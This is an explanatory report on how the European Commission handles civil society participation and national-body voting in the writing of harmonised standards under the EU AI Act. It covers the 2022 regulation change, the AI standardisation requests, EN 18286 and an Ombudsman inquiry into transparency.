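# How the European Commission treats civil society participation and voting in AI Act standardisation

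## Who writes the standards behind the AI Act, and who may vote on them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and many of its most detailed duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems. The Act was published in July 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Its requirements for high-risk systems are general, and standards are meant to supply much of the technical detail. Two private bodies write these standards, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart). Their members are national standardisation bodies, such as DIN in Germany, and only members can vote. European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small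 businesses can join meetings and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote. The European Commission, which requests the standards and decides whether they gain legal effect, has addressed the role of these organisations several times since 2022.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. Providers don't have to follow the standard and can prove compliance another way, but following it gives them legal certainty. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in 2025, the Commission traced this method to the "New Approach" of 1985, which confined legislation to "essential requirements" and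 left the technical details to standards. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. The Commission interprets this status as beginning only when the reference is published in the Official Journal.

### From request to Official Journal

The procedure comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012). EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, is an example of the procedure in use and the first standard to be published in support of the AI Act.

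The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which specifies what the standards organisations are to write and by when. Under Article 10 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, it consults the standards organisations and the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, then submits a draft request to a committee of member-state representatives, which can block it. The Commission issued a request for AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. It lists the provisions covered as Articles 10 to 15, 17 (on quality management) and 43 of the AI Act.

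CEN and CENELEC then have one month to say whether they accept the request. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), their Technical Boards, where each member has one permanent delegate, decide this by weighted vote. Since a 2022 amendment, only national bodies may take this decision, accept the new work items that a request calls for, or adopt the resulting standards.

JTC 21, the joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI in June 2021, drafts standards in working groups, in this case Working Group 2, "Operational aspects". National bodies appoint most of the group's experts to serve in a personal capacity, and organisations with observer status in the committee may also send experts. None of them casts a national vote. The group works towards consensus, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial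 issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Under that definition, a consumer or trade union expert who keeps objecting is a real obstacle to consensus.

The members of JTC 21, the parent committee, are the national bodies, with one common delegation per country. The chair, who has no vote, judges whether consensus exists. If all efforts to reach consensus have failed, a majority of the members can still send the draft forward. They must record any sustained opposition, including that of partner organisations.

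National bodies then collect comments and cast a first vote in the public enquiry. It lasts twelve weeks, and a member can ask in advance for four more. The enquiry on this draft began on 30 October 2025, according to the online catalogue entry *prEN 18286* (iTeh Standards). DIN (2026) published the draft in German and English on 20 February 2026 and took public comments until 20 April. If the European enquiry kept to its timetable, those comments came too late for Germany's vote at that stage, though DIN's own committee may well have worked on the text earlier. JTC 21 has to evaluate every comment and decide what to do about it. The committee may skip the last ballot if the vote is positive and it accepts no technical changes.

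EN 18286 went to the formal vote, the last ballot, which lasts eight weeks. National bodies can approve, disapprove or abstain. They must justify a disapproval and cannot attach conditions to an approval. At this stage, the text can change only to correct obvious editorial errors or, in exceptional cases, to make limited technical fixes to a deficient text. Other comments wait for the standard's next review. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives 11 June 2026 as the date the vote closed, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July.

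A published standard carries no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes its reference. The Commission and the standards organisations first assess whether the text fulfils the request. If it does, and the standard also satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission must publish the reference "without delay". Otherwise, the Commission can withhold the reference and consider adopting its own technical rules, called common specifications. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026.

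A member state or the European Parliament can still object under Article 11 if it believes a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover, but it must explain why in detail. The Commission decides after consulting the relevant committee or other experts. It can publish the reference, publish it with restrictions or refuse to publish it if the standard has not yet been cited, and it can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference after citation. Consumer groups and trade unions cannot start this procedure themselves and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

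### What Article 5 gives, and to whom

Article 5 is the provision that advocates of wider participation usually start from. It places a duty on CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the telecommunications standards body. They must "encourage and facilitate" appropriate representation and effective participation by all relevant stakeholders, including small and medium-sized enterprises, consumer organisations and environmental and social stakeholders. They must do so in particular through the European organisations that receive EU funding under the regulation, in policy development and at five stages of a standard's life:

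- the proposal and acceptance of new work items
- the technical discussion of proposals
- the submission of comments on drafts
- the revision of existing standards
- the spreading of information about adopted standards

The list does not include adoption, and Article 5 grants no vote at any stage. The first item covers the acceptance of new work, but where the Commission has requested the work, Article 10 reserves that decision to national bodies, so other participants can only advise.

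The standards organisations must report to the Commission every year on this duty, and lump-sum EU grants for writing requested standards normally depend on these groups being appropriately represented and able to participate. These rules support access to the process but do not guarantee any influence on the text.

Annex III limits the funding to organisations representing small and medium-sized enterprises, consumers, environmental interests or social interests. Each organisation must be non-governmental and non-profit, and its statutory aims must include representing its group in European standardisation. It also needs a mandate from national non-profit organisations of the relevant kind in at least two thirds of the member states, currently 18 of 27. Consumer, environmental and social organisations must also be independent of industry and other conflicting interests. Annex III does not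 apply this condition to organisations representing small and medium-sized enterprises, for which it would make little sense.

The four Annex III organisations are Small Business Standards (SBS), the consumer body ANEC, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). All four follow the work of JTC 21.

CEN-CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021), usually known as Guide 25, sets out their rights inside CEN and CENELEC. They may attend any technical committee as observers and any of its working groups as experts, whereas other partner organisations need permission for each committee. They see working documents, can propose texts and can comment on drafts. They also observe the General Assemblies and the Technical Boards. They can appeal, but only over work they contributed to. Guide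 25 gives them "no voting rights" at each level.

Only these four organisations can file an "Opinion" during the enquiry and the formal vote. It is marked favourable or not favourable, and every voter can see it while the ballot is open. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had this right since 2017 and SBS since September 2024. The right is valuable because, while a draft is out for a vote, the rules forbid formal discussion of it in official meetings and the circulation of positions through official IT tools. But CEN-CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* states that the Opinion "does not affect the outcome of the vote".

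### Counting a vote

JTC 21 serves both organisations, and each draft follows the rules of whichever one leads on it. The cover page of the EN 18286 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), submits it to CEN members, so CEN's thresholds are the ones to look at. A draft needs at least 55% of the votes cast. The countries voting in favour must also hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Abstentions drop out of both sums. (CENELEC asks for a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes.)

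When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area, known in the rules as "Blue-type" members. The second count excludes Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, a positive result among the 29 is enough for adoption. If the draft passes the count of all members but fails among the 29, it is "pending". It goes back to the committee for advice and then to the Technical Board. If the Board finds no consensus, the 29 decide by weighted vote.

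Here is an invented case. JTC 21 sends a draft to formal vote under CEN's rules, and all four Annex III organisations file unfavourable Opinions. The national bodies of France, Spain, Belgium, Austria, Denmark and Ireland vote against. Greece and Cyprus abstain. The other 26 members vote in favour. With the population figures that CEN uses for 2026, the result is this:

| Count | Votes in favour | Population in favour | Result |
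|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 466.8 of 616.6 million (75.7%) | Passes |
| European Economic Area members | 21 of 27 (77.8%) | 294.7 of 444.4 million (66.3%) | Passes |

The standard is adopted, and national bodies that voted against it must still publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The four organisations did not all welcome the draft, but their opinions do not affect the numbers in the table.

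Their opposition does have procedural effects. The voters see the four Opinions before they decide, and the Opinions go into the record of the result. JTC 21 has to consider them at its first opportunity, normally its next meeting, and agree on a follow-up, but by then the text is closed. If one of the organisations appeals, the Technical Board cannot simply note the approval. However, the same Board, on which the national bodies' delegates sit, also rules on appeals.

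An Annex III organisation has a better chance of changing the result by persuading the national bodies that vote. In this example, the second count clears the population threshold by only 1.3 percentage points. Suppose ANEC's Opinion convinces the Bulgarian body, which represents 6.4 million people, to vote against the draft. Support in the second count then falls to 64.9%, and the draft is pending. If Bulgaria abstained instead, support would be 65.8% and the draft would still pass. The organisation therefore has to find a national body whose vote can change the result and persuade it to vote against the draft rather than abstain.

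### The argument over national voting

The argument for leaving votes to national bodies is that societal groups can already take part through them. A member's delegation must present a national view that "takes account of all interests affected by the work". CEN-CENELEC's Guide 25 describes the national bodies as the place where "national opinions are formed, votes are decided, and consensus has to be reached". Under this model, a consumer association in Portugal argues its case in the Portuguese committee, and the Portuguese vote reflects the outcome.

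There are reasons for this voting model besides habit. The bodies that vote must also put the standard into effect. Their votes are weighted by population, which roughly links them to the number of people affected, and it is hard to see what weight ANEC or ETUC should carry in such a formula. Giving these European organisations their own vote could also count the same interest twice, once through the national position and once directly.

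All of this assumes that national consultation works. KAN's *Annex III organizations*, a text from a German body concerned with occupational safety in standardisation, points out that private law governs the European standards organisations, so they do not automatically represent the interests of wider society. The CEN-CENELEC page on Opinions concedes that the expertise needed to represent societal stakeholders and small firms at national level "is often weak or absent". This admission deserves some weight because CEN and CENELEC run the system, but "often" does not specify how common the problem is or which countries have it.

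At a seminar in January 2026, ETUC said in slides included in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026) that it can influence votes through the national bodies, but does not have an expert for each of the 34 members. It has about 14 to 17 experts active in technical committees, covering everything from face masks to wind turbines. A company that pays to take part can expect a return because it needs the standard to sell its products, but a trade union gets no such return and needs funding. ETUC called the right of Opinion "nice to have", with "limited teeth", and said it uses it very little.

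These complaints are stronger objections to how national voting works in practice than to the principle. If the problem is that unions and consumer groups are missing from national committees, funding their participation would address it at least as directly as giving them a vote at European level. The four organisations have not always asked for such a vote. In comments on a review of CEN and CENELEC's governance, published by ETUC (2024), they proposed a new "Associate membership" that would recognise their special role but come "without voting rights".

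## What did the Commission change in 2022, and who gained the votes?

In 2022 the Commission set out to make national voting a legal requirement for the standards it requests. CEN and CENELEC already voted by country, so the plan required little change from them. The Commission was most worried about ETSI, where companies can join directly and vote as members.

### The complaint about company votes

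The European Commission set out the complaint behind the reform in *An EU Strategy on Standardisation*, a policy paper of 2 February 2022. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI may carry out the Commission's requests, and the Commission argued that this privilege brings responsibilities because standards now also have to reflect "core EU democratic values and interests". It was concerned that decision-making, "in particular in ETSI", gave "uneven voting power to certain corporate interests", and said that some multinationals had acquired more votes than "the bodies that represent the entire stakeholder community", presumably meaning the national standardisation bodies. The Commission named no company and gave no vote counts, so the size of the imbalance is hard to judge.

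That passage also did not specify where the multinationals came from. In its press release, the European Commission (2022) said more plainly that standards supporting EU law "must be decided by European players". Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (*In Support of Market-Driven Standards*) thought the reform was motivated mainly by a belief that the system favoured multinationals from outside the EU. They opposed the reform, but ETUC (2022), which broadly supported it, made a similar complaint in an April assessment, writing that only organisations with ample resources could still influence standards and that several of these had head offices outside Europe.

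The Commission relied on the national bodies to include civil society. Once these bodies made the decisions, it expected "a balanced representation that includes societal stakeholders" within them to make the process more open. It also wanted small firms to have better access to drafting and to finished standards. It called on the three standards organisations to propose governance reforms by the end of the year and announced a peer review in which member states and national bodies would compare their practices. The strategy did not suggest a vote for the European organisations that represent consumers, workers or the environment.

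### Three decisions for national bodies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) turned the voting plan into law by adding a paragraph, 2a, to Article 10 of the 2012 regulation. When the Commission has requested the work, only representatives of national standardisation bodies may now decide on:

- accepting or refusing the request
- accepting the new work items needed to fulfil it
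- adopting, revising or withdrawing European standards and other deliverables

The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 14 December 2022. It has applied since 9 July 2023, a delay that gave the standards organisations time to change their internal rules. The Commission may send requests only to organisations that comply, so one that let others take these decisions would receive no requests. The rule does not cover standards that the Commission did not request. ETUC put their number at more than 20,000, the largest part of the European collection.

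ETSI had the most to change. Its report on 2025 describes a split system in which companies remain members, propose work and draft standards, but the national bodies make the final decision on whether to accept a request (ETSI, 2025). ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS are full members of ETSI at a reduced contribution of €2,100. They have the same right to vote as any other member but, like the companies, cannot vote on the three reserved decisions.

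The four organisations have advisory roles at ETSI. They belong to a permanent group, launched by ETSI in January 2026, that discusses draft requests before the national bodies decide. ETSI also invites their comments while approving European Standards. One of them has a reserved seat on the Board, and another seat is reserved for an "advocate" they nominate together. However, they need people to use these rights. At the end of 2025, SBS had 13 representatives registered with ETSI, and ETUC had one.

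In CEN and CENELEC, the reform mainly affected members from outside the European Economic Area (EEA). CEN and CENELEC (2023) announced that their Technical Boards had unanimously agreed on new rules for requested work, covering all decisions launched from 10 July 2023. The second count stops bodies from countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye from blocking a draft that EEA members support. Agence Europe (2022) reported this as a central part of the political agreement. For JTC 21, and so for standards under the AI Act, this is the most important part of the reform. It did not change the position of the Annex III organisations.

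### What Parliament and the Council added

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) had no impact assessment because the Commission considered the amendment limited and technical. The Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement Européen et du Conseil* (2022), a negotiating mandate from April, reports that national delegations broadly supported the text and that the Council presidency saw no need to change it. The Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments in early October. According to the European Parliament's *European standards and European standardisation deliverables* (2022), the Parliament adopted them on 22 November by 626 votes to 4, with 5 abstentions.

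A marked-up version in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) shows what they changed. These are the changes that concern stakeholders:

| Part of the text | Commission's proposal | Adopted regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 4 | Warns that "unrestricted participation of any stakeholder" in decisions may harm EU and public interests | Drops the warning and calls for decisions that take those interests into account |
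| Recital 5 | No equivalent | Balanced representation of small firms and of environmental, social and consumer interests "should be ensured" |
| Recital 6 | National bodies are "best placed" to protect public interests | Keeps this, "without affecting the important role" of other stakeholders |
| Article 10(2a), opening | National bodies decide "exclusively" | Keeps this, "without prejudice to other advisory opinions" |
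| Article 10(2a), point (a) | Covers the acceptance, refusal and execution of requests | Covers acceptance and refusal only |
| Article 10(2a), point (b) | Covers all new work items | Covers only those needed for the request |

Removing "execution" may have helped societal groups more than any of the friendlier wording. Executing a request means drafting the standards, and consumer and trade union experts help with that. The change ruled out reading the text as reserving drafting for national bodies. The Commission may never have intended that reading. In its May comments, ETUC (2022) understood the proposal to limit only decisions, "not the actual execution".

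Recitals, such as recital 5, give the reasons for an EU law, and courts can use them to interpret an unclear article. They create no rights or duties by themselves and cannot override an article's plain wording. Here the word "exclusively" leaves little to interpret. ANEC could cite recital 5 to argue that CEN should take its views seriously, but not to claim a vote. The binding duty is still Article 5's "encourage and facilitate", which is weaker than the recital's "ensured".

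ETUC had wanted the balance requirement in the article itself. Its amendment would have given the decisions to national bodies "which include a balanced representation of all stakeholders", notably trade unions. Since the Commission may send requests only to organisations that comply with this article, balance inside the national bodies would have become a condition for receiving requests. That would have given the requirement some force, but it would have been hard to apply. Someone would have had to measure balance in every national body, and a single poorly composed committee might have put a European standard in doubt. The Parliament and the Council put balance in the recital instead.

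Carvalho proposed in *3 Amendments of Maria da Graça CARVALHO related to 2022/0021(COD)* that national delegations or representatives should "ultimately" take the decisions, rather than "exclusively", which would have loosened national control. The adopted regulation kept "exclusively".

### Support from societal groups, objections from industry

The organisations without a vote did not campaign against the reform. ETUC welcomed the stronger role for national bodies but said that letting them make the decisions was "not enough" if they spoke mainly for industry. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body made up of employers, workers and other civil society groups, took a similar position. Its *Standardisation strategy / Standardisation Regulation* (2022), adopted by 186 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions, welcomed a review of governance. It asked the Commission to specify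 how it would hold member states accountable for civil society's participation, and to provide more money for groups with few resources. Neither ETUC nor the Committee asked for European societal organisations to have a vote.

Much of the resistance came from business. Agence Europe's *EU standardisation strategy worries industry* (2022) reported that seventeen associations, including BusinessEurope, wanted to keep industry "in the driving seat". Bauer and colleagues warned that the EU's pursuit of more control over technical standards risked destroying what made the system valuable. Their concern is reasonable with regard to expertise, since companies supply many of the people who write standards. But the regulation restricts only who takes the formal decisions, and companies can still draft standards in ETSI and elsewhere.

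### What came of the governance reform and the peer review

The Commission had asked the standards organisations to address "uneven and intransparent representation of industrial interests", to involve civil society, small firms and users more, and to consider free access to standards. It would consider revising the 2012 regulation if progress was insufficient.

In December 2022, the month of the deadline, the four Annex III organisations sent CEN and CENELEC a joint proposal, *CEN and CENELEC's governance review in support of inclusiveness* (2022), whose full text appears in SBS's *Proposal of the Annex III*. They asked for associate membership, a wider right of appeal, the right to chair technical committees or run their secretariats, and the right of Opinion for SBS, which has since received it. In February 2024, more than a year after the deadline, the four were still commenting on a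 governance review, and ETUC published their request that it should "also focus" on inclusiveness. The strategy therefore led to some change in CEN and CENELEC, but slowly, and it did not change the voting rules. ETSI was judged more favourably. According to ETSI (2026), a Commission representative praised its efforts on transparency and inclusiveness at its 2026 General Assembly.

The peer review also started late. The Commission had promised to launch it by the end of 2022, but the responsible working group began only in June 2023. The group belonged to the High-Level Forum, which the Commission had set up under the strategy to bring together governments, standards bodies, industry and civil society. SBS and CEN-CENELEC led the work jointly, although ETUC had wanted an independent review rather than one by peers. The group's report, *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)*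 (High-Level Forum, 2024), draws on 20 interviews and on answers from 35 national standardisation bodies, 14 member states and 161 national stakeholders.

About 90% of the national bodies said they tracked which groups took part, but 60% had no measures for when a group was missing from a technical committee. Only 54% had a dedicated contact person for underrepresented groups, and 57% gave small firms and societal groups permanent places in their governing or advisory bodies. Seventy per cent of the national bodies thought underrepresented groups lacked technical knowledge, but only 9% of the stakeholders named this as an obstacle. Half of the environmental organisations complained of a lack of influence, compared with 20% of large companies.

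These figures need some caution because people who answer a long questionnaire about standards probably know more about the subject than most, and some groups were very small. Trade unions, for example, made up about 11% of the national stakeholders, or roughly 18 respondents. The working group also issued non-binding recommendations to national bodies and governments.

### Did the reform serve the public interest or exclude societal groups?

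The argument that the reform serves the public interest is strongest for ETSI, where a company with many votes can no longer use them to decide whether ETSI accepts a request or adopts a requested standard. A national body has to consult more widely than a single company does. The European Commission (2023) later argued that these consultations make the process more inclusive and that national decisions add "minimal checks and balances".

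Companies still have a say when a decision moves to a national body, because they sit on the national committees that prepare the votes. The joint proposal of December 2022 criticises many national bodies for counting every participant in these committees equally. A trade union with a million members then has the same weight as one company. Foreign-owned companies can take part too. For example, ETSI's report lists the Dutch certification branch of BSI, the British standards group, as a member of the Dutch committee on AI and big data. In a report from the same package as the reform proposal, the European Commission (2022) acknowledged that, according to civil society and small firms, access to national bodies' activities "remains a challenge". The reform gave those bodies more power without requiring them to become more balanced, so its public benefit depends on the quality of consultation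 in each country.

The charge that the reform wrote the exclusion of societal groups into law is legally correct. Before July 2023, Annex III organisations had no vote in CEN and CENELEC because of those bodies' own rules. The two bodies could in principle have changed these rules and given ANEC a vote on a requested AI standard. If they did so now, the Commission could no longer send them requests, and only new EU legislation could change that. The four organisations are voting members of ETSI, but the regulation excludes their votes from the decisions with the greatest legal weight.

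The charge is less convincing as an account of the Commission's aims. The Commission's complaint was about multinationals, and the final text protects advisory opinions and leaves drafting open. The practical loss in CEN and CENELEC was also small, because the regulation ruled out a vote that the four organisations were not seeking. Their joint proposal, published in the same month as the regulation, did not ask for one.

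## What has the Commission required and checked in the AI standards work?

Consumer groups and trade unions have no vote on requested standards, so they have to influence the AI standards mainly during drafting. The Commission sets conditions for that drafting in its standardisation requests. It has issued two for AI, M/593 in May 2023 and M/613 in June 2025, and it circulated a draft of the first in December 2022.

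*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU had never used harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. The European Ombudsman concluded in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

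### From "ensured" to "facilitated"

The draft of the first request was firmly worded. Under the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), CEN and CENELEC were expected to "take all steps to ensure the involvement" of small firms and civil society organisations, at national as well as European level. Their work programme had to list the actions they would take to ensure this involvement and to gather expertise on fundamental rights. Every six months they had to send evidence of how they had "planned for and ensured" the involvement. They also had to report any "undue interference" aimed at jeopardising the Commission's policy objectives, the public interest or the rights of people with disabilities.

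The Commission adopted the request on 22 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. In September 2024, after the Act had become law, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission first planned to amend the request, and its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), dated 14 January, set new deadlines and required a revised work programme to include the "actions" already required in the original.

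The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals and replaces the 2023 request instead of amending it as planned, because of "the extent of the amendments required" and for clarity. The Commission has since called the new request an "amended version". That is legally wrong, but it is a fair description of the content, since the list of ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, stayed the same.

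| | December 2022 draft | May 2023 request | June 2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reports | Every six months | Every six months | Every three months |
| Final report due | 31 January 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Request expires | 30 November 2025 | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |
| Actions on participation in the work programme | Required | Required | Not mentioned |

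The 2025 request is weaker on participation than the 2022 draft. CEN and CENELEC now have to "describe" how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of stakeholders, including small firms and societal groups. "Facilitated" echoes Article 5 of the 2012 regulation, so the request adds little on participation beyond a duty to report. The updated work programme must contain detailed planning for each standard, but the request no longer requires a plan on participation. The old plan may have survived, since CEN and CENELEC only had to update the programme "to the extent necessary". They must still gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection. Neither the request nor the 2022 draft mentions votes.

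Requiring reports every three months instead of six may also have made less difference than it seems. The Commission adopted the new request on 23 June 2025 and asked for the standards and the final report by 31 August. If the three months ran from adoption, the first progress report was due in late September, after the final report. In its reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026, the Commission still wrote that CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months, the interval in the request it had repealed.

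### Balance under Article 40, and what happens if it is missing

Article 40 of the AI Act gives harmonised standards their presumption of conformity and also sets aims for the people who write them. The European Commission's 2025 request restates these aims, asking CEN and CENELEC to improve governance by "ensuring a balanced representation of interests" and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. This goes further than Article 5 of the 2012 regulation, which requires them to "encourage and facilitate" participation. However, they are to do this "in accordance with" Articles 5, 6 and 7 of that regulation, which cover stakeholder participation, small firms' access to standards and the role of public authorities, so they can argue that meeting those older and weaker duties is enough.

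The request mentions balance only in a recital. Its reporting article refers to Article 5 and, separately, requires the two bodies to describe their "best efforts" to meet the AI Act's objectives. The Commission could use this second duty to ask about balance, but it would have to decide what balance means, because the request sets no quota or other measure.

Neither the 2022 draft nor the 2025 request attaches a consequence to poor participation. If CEN and CENELEC decline the 2025 request, the 2023 version continues to apply. (The clause cites the wrong decision number, apparently by mistake.) But if they accept the request and then fail to involve trade unions, the only follow-up the text provides for is the next report. The Commission responded to the delays by moving the deadline and asking for more frequent reports, which suggests how it handles failure in practice.

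The Commission has a stronger power, which is to refuse to publish a standard's reference. In principle it could refuse on procedural grounds too, since it says it must ensure that standards are "procedurally developed according to underlying EU law". But the criteria it described to the Ombudsman concern the standard's text, not who took part in writing it. They include whether the standard agrees with EU legislation, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and contains reproducible tests.

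### Close checks on content, lighter ones on participation

The Commission has put considerable effort into checking the content of the standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend plenary and working group meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also judged that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management systems, could not be used for the Act's quality management rules, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense.

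For participation, the Commission relies largely on what CEN and CENELEC report and on what its own officials see in meetings. It described the role of the four Annex III organisations as follows:

| Organisation | Role in JTC 21, according to the Commission |
|---|---|
| SBS (small businesses) | Convenes Working Group 2, which handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
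| ETUC (workers) | Leads the Inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |
| ANEC (consumers) | Has experts in all working groups and set up its own task force on AI and consumers |
| ECOS (environment) | Seems to monitor the work without joining technical discussions |

The most important of these positions is the convenorship of Working Group 2, which produces some of the main standards under the Act. The organisation that represents small companies holds it. The Commission also named 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as civil society organisations outside the Annex III system that take an active part.

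SBS and ETUC initiated the Inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. It began in Working Group 2 and later moved to Working Group 1, the committee's strategic advisory group, because its subject concerned all of JTC 21's work. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and someone from ANEC recently became co-chair. The group meets monthly, and its active members include Commission officials and a few industry representatives. By early 2026 it had helped produce ten issues of a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers and had proposed measures to make the work more inclusive. The proposals are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so the public cannot compare them with what JTC 21 has done since.

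### The shortcut of October 2025

The August 2025 deadline passed before any of the AI standards had reached public enquiry. In October, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. A small drafting group would finish six delayed drafts, and a standard could be published after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote that normally follows.

The drafting group is probably the greater risk for societal groups. A trade union or consumer organisation with few experts has the most influence while the wording is still open, but a small group settles much of the wording before others see it. If the working groups then review the text, ANEC and ETUC can still object, though it is largely finished by then.

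Losing the formal vote would affect civil society organisations less than losing the enquiry, because the text can hardly change by then. They would still lose one of their two chances to file an Opinion, and the only one that covers the text as revised after the enquiry. EN 18286 did go to a formal vote, so they kept both chances.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the decision has affected participation in the other drafts. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published a month after the decision, says that confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing projects and refers readers to their national standardisation body for details. There was also a case for hurrying, because without harmonised standards providers have to work out for themselves how to meet the Act's requirements, and small firms are probably the least able to do so.

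In February 2026 the European Commission said it was "aware and concerned by the delay". It was not planning to write common specifications at that stage but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. In October the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, which covers one of the ten areas in the request. The request expires at the end of February 2027 unless the Commission extends it.

### Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint

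In December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying, sent the Commission questions about JTC 21. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, called transparency a key principle of standardisation and noted that it is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. However, under the same code, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without their consent.

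The group met Commission officials a week later. In May 2025 it asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Some Commission officials can open JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform, but it lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

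Corporate Europe Observatory had by then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Its complaint of 16 July 2025 relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work behind them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if standards are law, the principles of openness and accountability should also apply to how they are made.

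It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise on policy and legislation. Experts' affiliations would be public, consultants would name the clients they represent, and minutes and working documents would be open to everyone. It also wanted the Commission to improve the balance of interests.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her letter, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She was particularly interested in the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produce them. This seemed to her "difficult to reconcile with recent case law".

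### When does a standard become law?

The Commission partly gave way in its reply of 12 February 2026. It accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and recognised its "central role" before, during and after the drafting. But it maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies, and that it could not interfere with that content as long as the standards met the legal requirements.

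The Commission conceded much less on transparency. It argued that *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to drafts, agendas, minutes or experts' contributions, because in its view a standard becomes EU law only once its reference is published. It added that it must refuse access to preparatory content because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also noted that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

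This is a reasonable reading of a judgment about finished standards, but the Commission went too far in concluding that the ruling leaves no room for an overriding public interest in the preparatory documents. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, notes that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, so the question is still open. Under the Commission's reading, the right of access begins only once the text is final, which is awkward for anyone who wants to influence a standard. The commercial argument is more persuasive for drafts, which CEN and CENELEC's members will later sell as standards, than for a list of employers.

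The Commission had a better argument against copying the expert group rules, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of people who know how the systems work. But the complainant's specific demands were mostly about disclosure, and an engineer from a large technology company can name her employer and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model "would have to be assessed".

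### Who has the majority?

Corporate Europe Observatory described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission replied with a survey, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together "represent more than half of the experts in JTC 21". It also defended industry's role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

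The Commission's figure comes from a questionnaire that the Inclusiveness task group launched on 14 March 2025, which also asked about nationality and gender. In its reply, the Commission does not give the response rate or a separate share for any of the four groups, and the full results are on the internal platform. The Commission also admits that it holds no official statistics on participation. Two months before the questionnaire began, it had told the complainant that the number of civil society experts was exceptionally high.

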